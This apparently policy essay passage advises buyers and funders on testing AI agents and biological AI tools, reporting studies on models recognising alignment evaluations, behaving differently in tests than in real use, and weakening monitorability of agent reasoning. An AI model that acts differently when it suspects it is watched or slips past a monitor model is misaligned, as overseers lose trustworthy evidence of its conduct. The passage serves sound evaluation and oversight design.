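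Leading models now often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model can consider this possibility without acting on it. Anthropic's own audits found that the model's internal state linked the suspicion to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gave little indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

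In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. Surprisingly, all six did worse in the tests. A buyer relying on such a test might make the mistake of rejecting a model that would have behaved acceptably, though accepting a dangerous one would be worse.

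Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Saying that the agent was being evaluated made no significant difference. Stating the test's true aim changed the success rate substantially, and stating a false aim changed it substantially in the opposite direction. The success rate therefore seems to depend more on what a model infers the test is about than on whether it infers that there is a test.

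Buyers should therefore build tests from their own real tasks and keep the purpose of the test out of anything the model reads. Suppliers usually add their own hidden instructions to a product, so buyers should ask to see these and require the supplier to use the same ones in the test and afterwards. Small firms have reasonably asked the government to describe its tests in advance. Buyers can do this in general terms, as long as the firm doesn't pass the description on to the model.

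The buyer should also keep testing after it accepts the product. For the first month, a benefits office could let an agent draft actions that staff carry out only after checking them. If the agent respected restrictions in 95% of the acceptance tests but only 85% of the drafts, the office should trust the second figure, and the contract should let it reject the product on that basis. OpenAI has started to track the gap between test results and actual use for its own models, and a large buyer could ask suppliers for their results.

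Monitoring an agent also has limits. A common method is to have a second AI model read the agent's actions and written reasoning and block anything harmful. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the institute's findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties this method depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A buyer would be unwise to rely on the agent's explanation of what it did. The buyer also needs logs of the files the agent opened and the messages it sent, and should limit what the agent can access.

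### Measuring lower risk

Funders and buyers can collect several kinds of evidence about a safeguard, and the kinds that are easiest to collect are the least informative about risk. The table compares these kinds of evidence for a protein-design model that a team hosts on a server with user checks.

| Evidence | What it shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A signed declaration | The team knows about the duty | Nobody checks the users |
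| Records of user checks | Somebody carries out the checks | An impostor could pass them |
| Attempts by outside testers to get in | How often the checks stop an impostor | A thief could steal the weights |
| Fewer cases of misuse | People are safer | Misuse may be too rare to count |

Most evidence on conditions covers only the first two rows of the table. For its evaluation, Stanford asked researchers whether their designs had changed. The Pentagon accepted contractors' assurances about security until its inspector general found that basic controls were missing.

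Sentinel Bio shows how a funder can aim for the third row. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set goals for DNA suppliers by 2030. The goals include having more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and having 90% correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They add that buying DNA should remain cheap and easy for legitimate customers. That last goal matters because a supplier could catch every dangerous order by turning everybody away.

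Funders could run a similar study of AI conditions. Suppose several of them pool 80 grants for biological AI tools that need user checks. All 80 teams accept the same safeguards, so the study leaves no tool unprotected. They also sign a yearly declaration that they are complying. A lottery splits the teams into two groups, and teams in one group know that outsiders will test their safeguards before the funder makes the last payment.

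A year after release, testers who don't know which group a team belongs to try to defeat the safeguards of all 80 tools. They might apply for access with a false affiliation, or use harmless stand-in tasks to see whether they can recover an ability the team filtered out. If the safeguards hold for 60% of the tools in the second group and 30% in the first, the prospect of a test has changed what teams do, even though the two groups' declarations might look identical.

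Forty tools in each group are about enough to detect a difference of that size. The usual formula for comparing two proportions, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm, is:

tools per group = 7.84 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.3)² ≈ 39

Detecting a smaller difference would take many more tools. If the true rates were 30% and 45%, each group would need about 160 tools, more than a few funders could supply in a year or two.

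The study would have to count teams that drop out. If the stricter terms drive ten careless teams to other funders, the group given those terms will look safer even though the ten teams' models still exist. The funders should therefore include every team in the results for its original group and try to find out whether the teams that left released their models elsewhere.

This design tests the effect of checking but not of the condition itself, because every team has the same condition. Funders could test the condition by phasing it in for lower-risk tools, using a lottery to decide which teams start this year and which start next year.

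Public buyers can often measure harm directly, because the harms they worry about are more common. Forty towns could agree to cap wrongly flagged benefit claims in their contracts, with a lottery again deciding which half starts this year and which half starts next year. Each town would also investigate a small random sample of claims, so that researchers could estimate how many of all claims were honest and how many were fraudulent. After a year, they could compare how many honest households each group of towns had investigated and how much fraud it had missed. Counting both would show whether a supplier had met the cap simply by flagging fewer claims.

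Funders can't count catastrophes in this way, so for biological tools the results of realistic tests are the closest available measure. Funders should publish the results for each group without naming the tools that failed.
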